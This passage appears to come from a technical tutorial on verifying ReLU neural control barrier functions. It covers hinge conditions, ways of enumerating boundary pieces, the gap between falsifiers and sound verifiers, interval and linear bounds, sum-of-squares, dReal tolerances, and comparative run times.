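Both linear regions of the third braking candidate are valid. Under the policy u = −min(1, max(0, x₂)), which brakes fully above 1 m/s and eases off below that, ḃ is x₂ for forward speeds up to 1 m/s, 2 − x₂ for higher forward speeds, and −x₂ for reversing speeds. These values are never negative, which proves invariance under this policy without a separate calculation for the hinge.

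One half of the theorem follows from continuity. If D is invariant, Nagumo's condition gives wᵢᵀF(x) ≥ 0 throughout the interior of each flat piece of the boundary. Because F is continuous, the inequality also holds at the edges and corners of that piece.

For the other half, suppose that the velocity v at a corner satisfies the inequality of every valid region there but lies outside the tangent cone. We can choose a direction in the cone's interior so that the straight segment from v to it crosses the cone's surface only in the interiors of facets. The segment first enters the cone through a facet that belongs to some valid region with slope w. For a direction d, the product wᵀd is zero on this facet, negative just outside the cone and positive just inside. Since the product changes at a constant rate along the segment, it must also be negative at v. So wᵀv < 0, which violates that region's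 inequality and contradicts the assumption. Therefore v is in the tangent cone, and Nagumo's theorem applies.

Ren and colleagues instead use the Clarke tangent cone, which contains only the directions that, to first order, do not leave D from the state itself or from any nearby state of D. At a corner, these are exactly the velocities that satisfy the inequalities of all the valid regions there. The paper relies on a known theorem that, for a Lipschitz F, checking the whole boundary with this smaller cone is equivalent to checking it with the ordinary tangent cone.

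### Regions that only touch the boundary

Leaving out the regions that only touch a corner makes the check correct as well as shorter. Let

b(x) = −x₂ − |x₁| + max(0, −x₂ − 2|x₁|),

so that D is the wedge x₂ ≤ −|x₁|, and let the velocity be (1, −1) everywhere. D is invariant, because the state moves parallel to the wedge's right side. But the last term creates two more regions in the middle of the wedge, which touch the boundary only at its tip. The one on the right has slope (−3, −2), so its product with the velocity is −1. A verifier that includes this region rejects a valid set, although at the tip, the region's only boundary state, the velocity does not point into the region.

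In theory, the conditions in the 2023 paper avoid this mistake, because they use a region's slope by itself only at boundary states in the region's interior, and this region has no such states. But standard optimisation software does not accept strict inequalities, so the solver has to include the region's edges and therefore the tip. Ren and colleagues conclude that, implemented this way, the 2023 method can verify a network but cannot refute one, because a reported failure may be false.

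*ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) handles kinks with Clarke's generalised gradient, which consists of the slopes of the adjoining pieces and all their weighted averages. Requiring that b not decrease when computed with any of these slopes is enough for invariance, but this condition would reject the wedge for the same reason.

### Why the diamond is not an exception

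The diamond passes the test for unlimited control on every side but is not invariant. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem checks a policy, which has to return a single control at (0, 1). The test for unlimited control checks each side separately for a control that works, so it can accept −5 on one side of the top and 5 on the other. If a policy returns 0 at the top, b falls at a rate of 5 under either slope. If it returns −5, the right side passes, but b falls at a rate of 10 under the left slope. The theorem's check therefore rejects the diamond under every Lipschitz policy.

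By the same reasoning, no Lipschitz policy can make the set invariant for the pointed obstacle, because its control at the tip would have to be both at least 0.5 and at most −0.5. A policy that switches between moving right at full speed when x₁ ≥ 0 and left at full speed otherwise does make the set invariant. Under this policy, |x₁| grows by 1 metre per second while x₂ grows by only 0.5 metres per second, so the robot never enters the obstacle.

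A set can satisfy the hinge condition even if only a switching policy can keep it invariant. A ReLU policy network is continuous and cannot switch like this, so it will fail at some states near the tip however long it trains. A designer who plans to run such a network should therefore check D against that network, using the theorem for fixed policies, rather than rely on the hinge condition alone.

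### Verifying and refuting 24 networks

Ren and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-stage procedure. For each valid region, an optimiser first looks for a boundary state where wᵢᵀF(x) is negative. Any such state refutes invariance, even if it does not minimise wᵢᵀF(x). If the optimiser finds none, the solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. If dReal reports a possible violation within its numerical tolerance, the result is inconclusive. For a linear system, solving a linear program is enough to check each region, so dReal is unnecessary.

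They tested the procedure on 24 trained networks for four systems and compared it with the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues.

| System | State variables | Verified | Refuted | Result of the 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 verified, 2 unknown |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 unknown, 2 out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 unknown, 2 out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 unknown, 2 out of memory |

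The procedure settled all 24 cases, 17 as valid and 7 as invalid. The 2023 method settled 5, and even those results depend on the assumption that its solver found the true minimum of every nonlinear problem. Once the regions were known, the optimiser took 13 seconds to refute the largest Decay network, whereas dReal took 725 seconds to prove that another Decay network had no violation. Listing the regions took most of the total time, which ranged from 4 seconds to more than 8 hours.

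Ren and colleagues' method was faster than the older one in 17 of the 18 cases that both completed, though they call it consistently faster. The exception was an Arch3 network with 128 neurons, which took 205 seconds with their method and 198 with the older one. They did not compare their method with the faster verifier in *SEEV*. None of the four systems has a control input, so the results show how well the method works for fixed dynamics but give no evidence about choosing controls at a hinge.

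The refuted networks for Decay show that a learned set can fail to be invariant even when the system is safe. Every trajectory of Decay moves in a straight line towards the origin, so none that starts in the initial set, a small ball around the origin, can reach the unsafe set around (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3). D is invariant if it contains the straight line from each of its states to the origin, so the two refuted networks must define sets with a dent or a gap that some of these lines cross.

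## Listing the linear pieces that meet the boundary, and what it costs

A verifier that searches one activation region at a time first needs a list of the regions that the boundary of D passes through. A network with 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ patterns of active and inactive neurons (about 18 billion billion), which is too many to try, and most of them belong to no state or to states far from the boundary. Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the relevant patterns by laying a grid over the state space. *SEEV* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the grid with a walk along the boundary.

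A fourth braking rule shows how both procedures work:

b(x) = 1 − x₁ − max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₂ − 1).

This rule requires one metre of distance from the wall for each m/s of forward speed up to 1 m/s, and two metres for each m/s above that. At top speed the vehicle must stay 3 metres from the wall, one metre less than under the third rule. Full braking raises ḃ to 1 − x₂ at speeds up to 1 m/s and to 2 − x₂ above that, and neither is negative in its speed range. The two neurons switch at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the boundary has three pieces. The first runs along the wall, the second from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the third from (0, 1) to (−2, 2).

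### Cutting the state space into cells

The 2023 method divides the state space into equal cells and computes a lower and an upper bound on b in each. If both bounds have the same sign, the boundary cannot pass through the cell, so the verifier drops that cell. In the cell with −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.5, the braking rule's b ranges from −2 to 2, so the verifier keeps the cell.

The verifier then works out which neurons can switch inside the cell. It uses interval bound propagation, which passes the input ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for each neuron's input. A neuron is active throughout the cell if its range is positive, inactive if its range is negative, and undecided if its range includes both signs. A cell with k undecided neurons has 2ᵏ candidate patterns. In the example, the first neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and the second's from −1.5 to 0.5,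 so both are undecided and there are four candidates.

A linear program tests each candidate pattern S:

find x in the cell with W̄(S)ᵀx + r̄(S) = 0 and x ∈ X̄(S).

If no such x exists, the verifier discards the pattern. Here it discards the pattern with the first neuron inactive and the second active, because it would require both x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1. It keeps the other three, which have solutions such as (1, −0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.4, 1.2).

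This list is complete for the examined box. The bounds always contain the true values of b, so the verifier never drops a cell that contains a boundary state, even if the boundary has several separate parts.

The amount of computation grows with the number of cells, which rises exponentially with dimension. Ten divisions per axis make 100 cells in two dimensions, a million in six and 100 million in eight. Larger cells reduce this number but leave more neurons undecided, and each undecided neuron doubles the number of candidates. The method also repeats work, because a region that spans fifty cells can be a candidate in all fifty.

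### Walking along the boundary

The procedure in *SEEV* needs one unsafe sample with b < 0 and one initial state with b > 0. Since b is continuous, it is zero somewhere on the line between them. The verifier takes the midpoint, reads off its activation pattern S, and solves the boundary linear program:

find x with W̄(S)ᵀx + r̄(S) = 0 and x ∈ X̄(S).

This is the earlier program without the cell. If it has a solution, S is the first boundary piece. Otherwise the verifier keeps the half of the line on which b changes sign and repeats the test at that half's midpoint. For the braking rule, b is −1 at (2, 0) and 3 at (−3, 1). At the midpoint (−0.5, 0.5), b is 1, so the midpoint is not on the boundary, but its region 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 meets the boundary and the search stops after one step. In general the search must succeed, because the midpoints converge to a boundary state and there are only finitely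 many regions.

From the first piece the verifier looks for neighbours by flipping one neuron at a time. For neuron i it solves the unstable-neuron linear program:

find x with W̄(S)ᵀx + r̄(S) = 0, pᵢ(S)ᵀx + cᵢ(S) = 0 and x ∈ X̄(S),

where pᵢ(S)ᵀx + cᵢ(S) is the neuron's input on this region. A solution is a boundary state at which neuron i switches, so the pattern with that neuron flipped joins a queue. The verifier takes patterns from the queue in order, confirms each with the boundary program, and flips its neurons in turn. This is a breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of a piece before it moves further away. It ends when the queue is empty.

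For the braking rule, the walk starts with the first neuron active and the second inactive. Flipping the first gives the solution (1, 0), and flipping the second gives (0, 1), so both neighbours join the queue. From the region for reversing speeds, flipping the second neuron would require both x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ = 1, so the impossible fourth pattern never enters the queue.

Flipping one neuron at a time is enough even where several switch together. At the top of the diamond, crossing from the right side to the left turns one neuron off and another on. A neuron whose input is zero outputs zero whether the pattern marks it active or inactive, so the corner solves the programs for every combination in between. The walk passes through these intermediate patterns, although their regions are only half-lines. On the diamond, it lists 12 patterns for four sides. Ren and colleagues avoid these extra patterns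 in their walk by testing whether each piece of boundary has full dimension.

A network with M neurons requires M flips at every piece. To reduce the computation for each flip, *SEEV* encloses the region in a box and uses the box's few inequalities instead of the region's many. This looser test keeps every true neighbour. It may also admit a pattern that does not meet the boundary, but the boundary program later rejects it.

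The paper's two algorithms need slight repairs before they can be implemented. As printed, the first computes the midpoint once, before the loop, instead of at every step. The second doesn't properly record which patterns it has already explored. Depending on how one reads its nesting, it either stops at the first piece or moves back and forth between neighbouring pieces forever.

### A hole that the walk does not reach

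The walk covers only the connected part of the boundary where it starts. Repeating the walk for each obstacle, as in the containment search, can still miss a hole that contains no obstacle.

Suppose training leaves b slightly negative on a small patch of safe states in the middle of D. The edge of this patch belongs to the boundary of D, but no walk along the outer boundary reaches it. The verifier may then pass D even if the system cannot avoid drifting from D into the patch. The system can still stay safe, because the patch contains no unsafe state and the outer boundary has passed every check. But D is not forward-invariant, and a safety filter based on b may find no permitted control at the edge of the patch. Checking every grid cell would find this edge.

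### Cheapest checks first

After listing the pieces, *SEEV* runs the containment search, then the invariance search on each piece. It lists and checks the hinges only after it has checked the pieces.

If the control is unlimited and g is a constant matrix G, a piece passes without any optimisation whenever W̄(S)ᵀG is not zero. For nonlinear dynamics, Zhang and colleagues suggest approximating the minimisation with bounds on how fast f and g can change.

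There can be far more hinges than pieces. The 2023 method counts every combination of regions that share a boundary state as a hinge. If r regions meet at one state, they form 2ʳ − 1 combinations, as Ren and colleagues point out. In six dimensions, five kinks can cross at a boundary state, so 32 regions can meet there and form more than four billion combinations.

*SEEV* builds combinations of regions step by step. It starts with pairs that differ in one neuron and solves a hinge linear program to find a state that lies in both regions and has b = 0. It keeps only the pairs with such a state, then checks whether a third region can be added, and continues this way up to a chosen size. Up to that size, this discards no combination that shares a boundary state, because adding a region to a set that shares no boundary state cannot create one.

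Even so, solving the nonlinear hinge program for every combination would take a lot of computation, so the verifier first quickly checks whether a single control works under every adjoining slope. The simplest candidate is u = 0, which works if the drift alone keeps b from falling. Zhang and colleagues add that bounds on f over a hinge can turn the nonlinear program into a linear one.

The fourth braking rule needs no hinge program. At (1, 0) the vehicle is at rest, so b does not change when u = 0. At (0, 1) it moves at 1 m/s, and b would fall if u = 0. But full braking gives ḃ = 0 under one slope and ḃ = 1 under the other, so a single control works for both regions.

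*SEEV* reports a time of zero for listing and checking hinges on nine of eleven networks. Five of the nine belong to systems without a control input, for which hinges need no separate check. The other four, all for drones, are better evidence that the easier conditions work. On the two spacecraft networks, the hinges took 2.7 and 14.3 seconds, about a quarter of the total time.

### Run times of the grid method in 2023

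Zhang and colleagues verified networks with two ReLU layers of 32 neurons for three systems, which allows a comparison across dimensions.

| System | State variables | Boundary patterns | Listing (s) | Checking (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 58 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Drone and tree trunk | 3 | 1,324 | 219 | 55 | 273 |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 207,405 | 12,108 | 1,798 | 13,906 |

The spacecraft network took almost four hours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dimension of the state affects computing time most. The three systems also differ in other ways, but the growth in the maximum number of linear regions with dimension supports this conclusion. A single layer of 32 neurons can divide the plane into at most 529 regions, three-dimensional space into 5,489 and six-dimensional space into 1,149,017.

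Larger networks also take longer to verify. For Darboux, a network with two layers of 64 neurons took 32 seconds, while one with two layers of 512 took 620 seconds, less than one of which was spent checking the pieces. For the drone, a network with two layers of 64 neurons took 11,749 seconds, all but 18 of them spent listing the pieces.

Much of the listing time seems to be spent on candidates that the verifier later discards. In the 2023 experiments on hi-ord₈, an eight-dimensional system, a network with one hidden layer of 8 neurons had 98 boundary patterns and took 3.7 seconds. A network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons had only 37 boundary patterns but took 35 seconds. The larger network has 65,536 possible patterns, compared with 256 for the smaller one.

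General-purpose solvers did worse than the grid method on all but the smallest networks. On a Darboux network with 20 neurons, dReal took 0.36 seconds and the grid method took 0.43. With 64 neurons in one layer, neither dReal nor Z3 finished within three hours, while the grid method took two seconds.

### The walk against the grid

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared the two procedures on the same four systems, using newly trained networks. The table shows the network with the most neurons that they tried for each system.

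| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Boundary pieces | *SEEV* (s) | 2023 method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 | 631 |
| Drone and tree trunk | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 | 207 |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 | 298.7 |
| hi-ord₈ | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 | more than 3 hours |

*SEEV* was faster on every network. Where the 2023 method finished within three hours, *SEEV*'s advantage ranged from about fivefold on a spacecraft network to about 190-fold on the larger Darboux network. That network has only 15 boundary pieces, but the 2023 method took 631 seconds on it, about as long as the 620 seconds it took on the earlier Darboux network, which has 1,150. The walk visited the 15 pieces in 3.3 seconds, with 1,024 neurons to flip at each, or 15,360 flips in total. That is too little time to solve a full linear program for every flip,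 so the enclosing boxes presumably ruled out most of them.

The 2023 method's failure to finish on the new hi-ord₈ networks, which had two or four layers, is more likely due to the combination of many dimensions and more neurons than to the number of dimensions alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the need to cover an eight-dimensional space, but the same method had verified the two small networks for this system in under 40 seconds.

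The walk still has to visit every boundary piece, and even a small network can have many. A spacecraft network with two layers of 16 neurons had 204,175 boundary pieces, even though it was trained with a mild penalty on their number. Without the penalty, verification timed out, so Zhang and colleagues could not train a verified network of this size.

These times are from 2023 and 2024, and later papers do not directly update them. Ren and colleagues tested other systems. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* reuses some test systems from earlier work, including the 2023 paper, but it describes a direct comparison with the 2023 method as not meaningful because its own networks use the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU.

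That paper's method covers the state space with simplices (triangles in the plane and their counterparts in higher dimensions) instead of listing linear pieces, and splits only the simplices where its bounds are too loose to decide. Verifying a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, on an older graphics card than the one used for *SEEV*. For four networks with two layers of 64 neurons, each on a different test problem, the time ranged from 1.7 seconds with 1,432 simplices to 2,147 seconds with about three million. Not listing the pieces saves some computation, but the number of subdivisions can still grow very large.

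## When finding no counterexample counts as proof

After listing the boundary pieces, the verifier has to solve a minimisation problem on each one. Nonlinear dynamics or a curved b can create several local minima, and a solver that stops at the wrong one returns a value that is too high. A negative value still gives a real counterexample, but a positive value doesn't prove that none exists, because the solver may have missed one.

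### A search that stops on the wrong side

Suppose D is the disc of radius 1, and the function that defines the safe region is

h(x) = 0.9 − x₁² + 0.2x₁.

A solver that starts on the right side of the circle and moves along it in the direction that decreases h will stop at (1, 0), where h = 0.1. This is a positive local minimum, since all nearby boundary states have a larger h. But h = −0.3 at (−1, 0), so D is not contained in C.

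The solver stops at (1, 0) from any start with x₁ > 0.1, which is about 47 per cent of the circle. The chance that ten random starts all end there is about 1 in 2,000, so repeating the search would almost certainly expose this violation. Other violations are much harder to find. If only one start in 10,000 leads to the violation, a thousand random starts will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and nobody knows in advance what fraction of starts will lead to a violation.

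A search like this is a falsifier, which can find counterexamples but proves nothing when it fails to find one. A sound verifier never passes a candidate that has a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction for the containment search in their 2026 paper on differential-algebraic systems, whose states must also satisfy fixed equations. A negative value of h refutes the candidate, but a nonnegative result proves containment only if the solver has found the global minimum.

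### Lower bounds that cover a whole range of states

Interval arithmetic can prove a bound for infinitely many states at once by bounding each term of a formula separately and adding the bounds. On the right half of the circle, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, so −x₁² is at least −1 and 0.2x₁ is at least 0. So h is at least 0.9 − 1 + 0 = −0.1.

This result is inconclusive because the bound uses x₁ = 1 in one term and x₁ = 0 in the other, and no state has both values. The mismatch is smaller on narrower ranges.

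| Range of x₁ | Lower bound on h |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.05 |

The last three ranges cover the right half, so h is at least 0.05 everywhere on it. The range from 0.5 to 1 is worth splitting because its bound would otherwise be exactly 0, which leaves no room for rounding errors.

In branch-and-bound, the verifier bounds the function on a region and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits the region and tries again. The verifier can't prove the left half safe this way, because any range that includes x₁ = −1 has a lower bound of −0.3 or less. A negative lower bound doesn't prove a region unsafe, as the range from 0 to 1 shows, so the verifier has to evaluate h at an actual state to find a counterexample.

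Linear bounds often need fewer splits because they keep x₁ in the formula until the end. Between 0 and 1, x₁² is at most x₁, so h is at least 0.9 − x₁ + 0.2x₁ = 0.9 − 0.8x₁. This bound is lowest at x₁ = 1, where it equals 0.1, the true minimum on the right half, so a single linear bound replaces three intervals.

Li and colleagues describe how to turn such bounds into a global optimiser. The solver uses gradient descent to find low values, and discards every region whose lower bound is higher than the lowest value found so far. In the example, descent from the right gives 0.1. The interval bound for the left half is −0.3, so a lower value is possible there and the solver keeps searching. Descent from the left then finds −0.3, which matches the bound, so the search ends.

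### Identities that prove a sign

Algebra offers another proof that the right half is safe. For every state on the circle,

h(x) = 0.1 + 0.4·[(1 − x₁)² + x₂²] + 0.5·x₁·[(1 − x₁)² + x₂²].

When x₁ ≥ 0, no term on the right side is negative, so h is at least 0.1. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out and replacing x₂² with 1 − x₁².

Sum-of-squares programming searches for such identities automatically. The designer sets a maximum degree for the polynomials, and a convex solver looks for suitable coefficients. If it finds them, the identity is a proof, apart from small rounding errors in the coefficients that a margin like the 0.1 above can absorb. If it finds none, no proof of that degree exists, but a higher degree may give one, and the candidate may still be valid.

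The search grows quickly with the number of state variables. An unknown sum of squares of degree 8 requires a matrix with 15 rows for two variables, 210 for six and 1,820 for twelve. Low degrees may not be enough even for small systems. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* mentions a report that the Darboux system, which has two state variables, has no barrier function of this kind with degree below 6. The restriction to polynomials also rules out ReLU and tanh networks.

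Zhang and colleagues use sums of squares to check containment for their wind turbine and report success with multipliers of degree 2. The program they print can't be the right test, however. It asks for sums of squares σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ that make

−1 + σ₀ + σ₁b + σ₂(−h − s²) + s²ᵏ

a sum of squares, where s is an extra variable, k is a whole number and a multiple of the turbine's algebraic constraint may be added. Setting σ₀ = 1 and the other multipliers to zero leaves s²ᵏ, which is always a sum of squares, so the program would pass any b. The identity from which they derive it, in which the same expression without the −1 equals zero, is sound. The turbine result is therefore convincing only if their software used the identity.

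### A solver that works to a tolerance

The verifier states the conditions for a counterexample, for instance b(x) = 0 and h(x) < 0, and a satisfiability solver such as dReal searches for a state that meets them. dReal accepts exponentials and trigonometric functions as well as polynomials.

dReal works to a tolerance δ and may count a condition as met if it is off by no more than δ. If it answers "no", no state meets the exact conditions, so the answer is a proof. If it answers "yes", some state comes within δ of being a counterexample, but the state may be perfectly good. When some state meets the looser conditions but none meets the exact ones, dReal may give either answer.

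The third braking rule, b(x) = 1 − x₁ − 2·max(0, x₂), is valid, as the piece-by-piece calculation showed. But on its boundary, the lowest h and the lowest rate of change of b under the best control are both exactly 0. The vehicle at rest at the wall has b = 0 and h = 0, so any decrease in h, however small, would satisfy the condition h < 0. A tolerance-based solver may therefore return this state as a counterexample, however small its tolerance δ is.

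Liu reports the same difficulty when he uses dReal to check that a controller can steer a system to its resting point. The required decrease in his Lyapunov function shrinks to zero at that point, so dReal may return false counterexamples near it. He therefore first verifies that the function decreases in a small region around the resting point under a linear controller that respects the control limits. He then checks the original condition only outside that region.

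For the braking vehicle, the designer can change the rule so that neither optimum is zero:

b(x) = 0.95 − x₁ − 2.1·max(0, x₂ + 0.1).

On the boundary of this fifth rule, h = 0.05 + 2.1·max(0, x₂ + 0.1), which is at least 0.05. Where x₂ > −0.1, full braking makes b rise at a rate of 2.1 − x₂, which is at least 0.1 up to the top speed of 2. Where x₂ < −0.1, b rises at a rate of −x₂ under any control, which is more than 0.1. At x₂ = −0.1, where the two slopes meet, full braking makes b rise at a rate of at least 0.1 with either slope.

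| | Third rule | Fifth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest h on the boundary | 0 | 0.05 |
| Lowest rate of b under the best control | 0 | 0.1 |
| Distance required at 2 m/s (m) | 4 | 4.46 |
| Distance required at rest (m) | 0 | 0.26 |

dReal can now confirm containment with any δ below 0.025. Since h is always at least 0.05 more than b, h cannot be as low as δ while b is as high as −δ. For invariance, any δ below 0.05 is small enough, even if dReal also loosens the speed limits. Li and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.001 in an example, which is well below both limits.

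With this margin, the vehicle needs 46 centimetres of extra distance at top speed and may no longer stop within 26 centimetres of the wall. The margin also covers some error in the model. The rule still passes if an unknown disturbance of up to about 0.04 acts on the vehicle's state, whereas the third rule fails with any disturbance.

### From a boundary to a band

The condition b(x) = 0 describes a surface with no thickness, and a solver that uses tolerances or boxes can't stay exactly on it. dReal may accept states where b is within δ of zero. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers the boundary with boxes and tests the invariance condition throughout each box. Both approaches search a thin band around the boundary. If the condition holds throughout the band, it holds on the boundary, but a failure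 may come from a state off the boundary, where the condition doesn't need to hold.

For some valid sets, the condition ḃ ≥ 0 fails in every band, however thin. In the earlier example ẋ = 10x(1 − x²) with b(x) = 1 − x², D is invariant, but ḃ = −20x²b is negative just inside the boundary.

Adding a rate function fixes this, since ḃ ≥ −20b holds throughout D. Hu and colleagues include such a term, which is zero on the boundary but makes the condition stricter outside D. With α(b) = 10b, a state where b = −0.01 passes only if some control makes b rise at a rate of at least 0.1. This would use up the fifth braking rule's entire invariance margin, so the boxes could not extend beyond b = −0.01.

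The width of the band depends on the slope of b as well as on the tolerance. With δ = 0.001, the band extends 0.001 to either side of the boundary if b(x) = x, but 0.1 if b(x) = x³, which defines the same set. The search region can therefore be large even with a small tolerance if the network's output is nearly flat at the boundary. Multiplying b by a large constant narrows the band without changing D.

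A strict margin guarantees that some band will pass, provided b is smooth and D is closed and bounded. If at every boundary state some control makes b rise, then by continuity the same is true slightly further in. Liu uses this argument for the band 0 ≤ b ≤ ε (in the sign convention used here) and uses dReal to find a suitable ε. His condition is stronger because the same control must also move the system towards its resting point. He needs the band because he blends a barrier function and a Lyapunov function across it into one that proves both safety and stability. In his two nonlinear examples, the regions he verifies are less conservative than those from a sum-of-squares method.

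When a solver returns a state from the band, the verifier should move it to the boundary and check it again. Inside an activation region, replacing x with x − b(x)W̄/‖W̄‖² makes b exactly zero in one step, as long as the new state is still in the region. If no permitted control keeps b from falling at the new state either, the counterexample is real.

### Linear bounds on a network

Branch-and-bound needs a bound for every region it creates, so each bound has to be cheap. Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes linear bounds for networks and for formulas that contain them. If the input z of a neuron max(0, z) ranges from z₁ < 0 to z₂ > 0, the neuron's output lies between two straight lines:

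cz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ z₂(z − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁),

where c can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier works backwards from the network's output. It replaces each neuron with one of its lines, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight, until only a linear function of the state is left.

For the fifth braking rule, this proves containment in one step. The unsafe region is x₁ > 1 with speeds from −2 to 2, so the neuron's input x₂ + 0.1 ranges from −1.9 to 2.1. The neuron has a negative weight, so its lower line gives an upper bound on b. With c = 0, that bound is 0.95 − x₁, which is below −0.05 throughout the unsafe region. The proof also covers the region's interior, so it doesn't need the test point that a boundary search would require.

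Checking invariance also requires bounds on the gradient of b. A neuron's slope is 1 in a box where it is always active and 0 in a box where it is always inactive. If the box contains the kink, the verifier can only bound the slope s between 0 and 1. Under full braking, b in the fifth rule changes at the rate −x₂ + 2.1s. If the verifier starts with the speed range from −2 to 2 and keeps halving any piece where its lower bound on this rate isn't positive, it finishes with seven pieces. The kink lies in the piece from −0.125 to −0.0625, where the rate is at least 0.0625 even if s is 0.

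Some valid ReLU networks can never pass this test, because the slope in a piece that contains a kink stays uncertain however finely the piece is split. For example, the pointed obstacle has b(x) = |x₁| − x₂, so the slope in the x₁ direction can be anything from −1 to 1 in any box around the tip. If it were 0, the sideways control would have no effect, and the conveyor would lower b at a rate of 0.5. The verifier has to allow for this case even though the robot can escape to either side.

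With general dynamics, the slope and the velocity both vary within a box, and the verifier has to bound their product. Suppose a slope p is at least p₁ and a velocity v is at least v₁. Then (p − p₁)(v − v₁) is not negative, which rearranges to

pv ≥ p₁v + v₁p − p₁v₁.

The right side is linear in p and v, so the verifier can insert its linear bounds for both. This is a McCormick relaxation. Its error is (p − p₁)(v − v₁), so halving the ranges of p and v cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

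Replacing the slope and the velocity by plain intervals before multiplying them would give a much looser bound. For the exact braking function b*, driving forward lowers b* at the rate x₂ and full braking raises it at the same rate, so the net rate of change is zero. If the velocity x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives a lower bound of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Linear bounds keep x₂ in both terms, so the terms cancel.

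Hu and colleagues identify this loss as a weakness of earlier verifiers and carry linear bounds through the whole product for ReLU networks. In tests on several robot models, they report a 20% higher verified rate than interval-based methods, in less total time. This rate measures how much of the boundary the method can certify, not how safe the system is, because a single uncertified box can contain the state where the system leaves D.

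Their method checks only invariance. They assume containment, reasoning that a designer can lower b by a constant until D fits inside C. This doesn't work for the disc around the tree trunk, where b(x) = 4 − ‖x‖² is highest at the centre of the trunk. Lowering b removes the safe states first, and D is empty by the time it excludes the whole trunk.

### Linear bounds against dReal

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* gives the most detailed timings. Its six test systems have two to four state variables and include the Darboux system, the drone and a cart with a pole hinged to it. The method bounds the network, its gradient and the dynamics on each simplex, and splits a simplex along its longest edge if the bounds are inconclusive. The paper also gives dReal's results on four of the networks.

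| Neurons per layer | Simplices examined | Linear bounds (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | no result given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | no result given |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than dReal in both cases that dReal completed. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the new method processes many simplices at once on a graphics card, which dReal does not use.

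Network size explains little of the variation in the table. The four networks with two layers of 64 neurons took roughly a millisecond per simplex, but the number of simplices they needed differed by a factor of about 2,000. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per simplex and needed relatively few simplices. The paper's plots show that the finest splitting occurs where b or the invariance condition is close to zero, so a network with larger margins should be quicker to verify.

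All six networks passed, so the experiments don't show how quickly the method refutes an invalid one. It can refute one in principle, because it also computes upper bounds on the invariance condition. If an upper bound is negative at a state that is certainly in D, that state violates the condition.

The condition, however, covers all of D and fixes the rate function at α(b) = b. A pass therefore proves more than a boundary search would, because it also guarantees that a safety filter with this α always has a permitted control in D. The paper treats any violation as proof that b is not a valid barrier function, but its own definition allows any suitable α, so a violation away from the boundary may rule out only this α. For example, the method would reject the valid set for ẋ = 10x(1 − x²), where a steeper α would satisfy the condition.

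The barrier test of Li and colleagues also covers all of D with a fixed α. Since α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, they test a box that contains D and require each state either to have b < 0 or to satisfy the condition. They find the best control by trying every corner of U. This is simple for one or two controls, but each additional control with its own limits doubles the number of corners. Hu and colleagues avoid this by computing the best control directly, as in the earlier formula for separate limits. The worked examples in Li and colleagues' tutorial cover stability, reachable states and planning, so they include no run times for barrier functions.

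### Choosing and combining solvers

| Solver | What it accepts | What a pass means | What a failure means | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or sampling | Any function it can evaluate | No counterexample found yet | A real counterexample, once checked | Violations that few starting points lead to |
| Sum of squares | Polynomials | Proof | No proof of the chosen degree | Number of state variables and degree |
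| dReal | Polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and networks built from them | Proof | A possible violation within the tolerance | Size of the network and number of state variables |
| Branch-and-bound with linear bounds | Networks and formulas made of operations with known linear bounds | Proof | A real violation if it returns a state, otherwise undecided | Small margins and number of state variables |

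Mixed-integer programming is another option for ReLU networks. It represents each undecided neuron with a 0-or-1 variable, and this encoding is exact when the rest of the problem is linear. Li and colleagues note that it suits relatively shallow networks with piecewise linear activations.

In practice, a verifier can combine several of these methods. α,β-CROWN starts with a falsifier, because it takes little compute and any counterexample it finds ends the search. The falsifier runs gradient descent from many states at once and moves each one back into the examined box after every step. If it finds nothing, the verifier computes one set of linear bounds for the whole box. It splits the box only if these bounds are inconclusive, and then searches again for counterexamples in the smaller boxes, where they may be easier to find.

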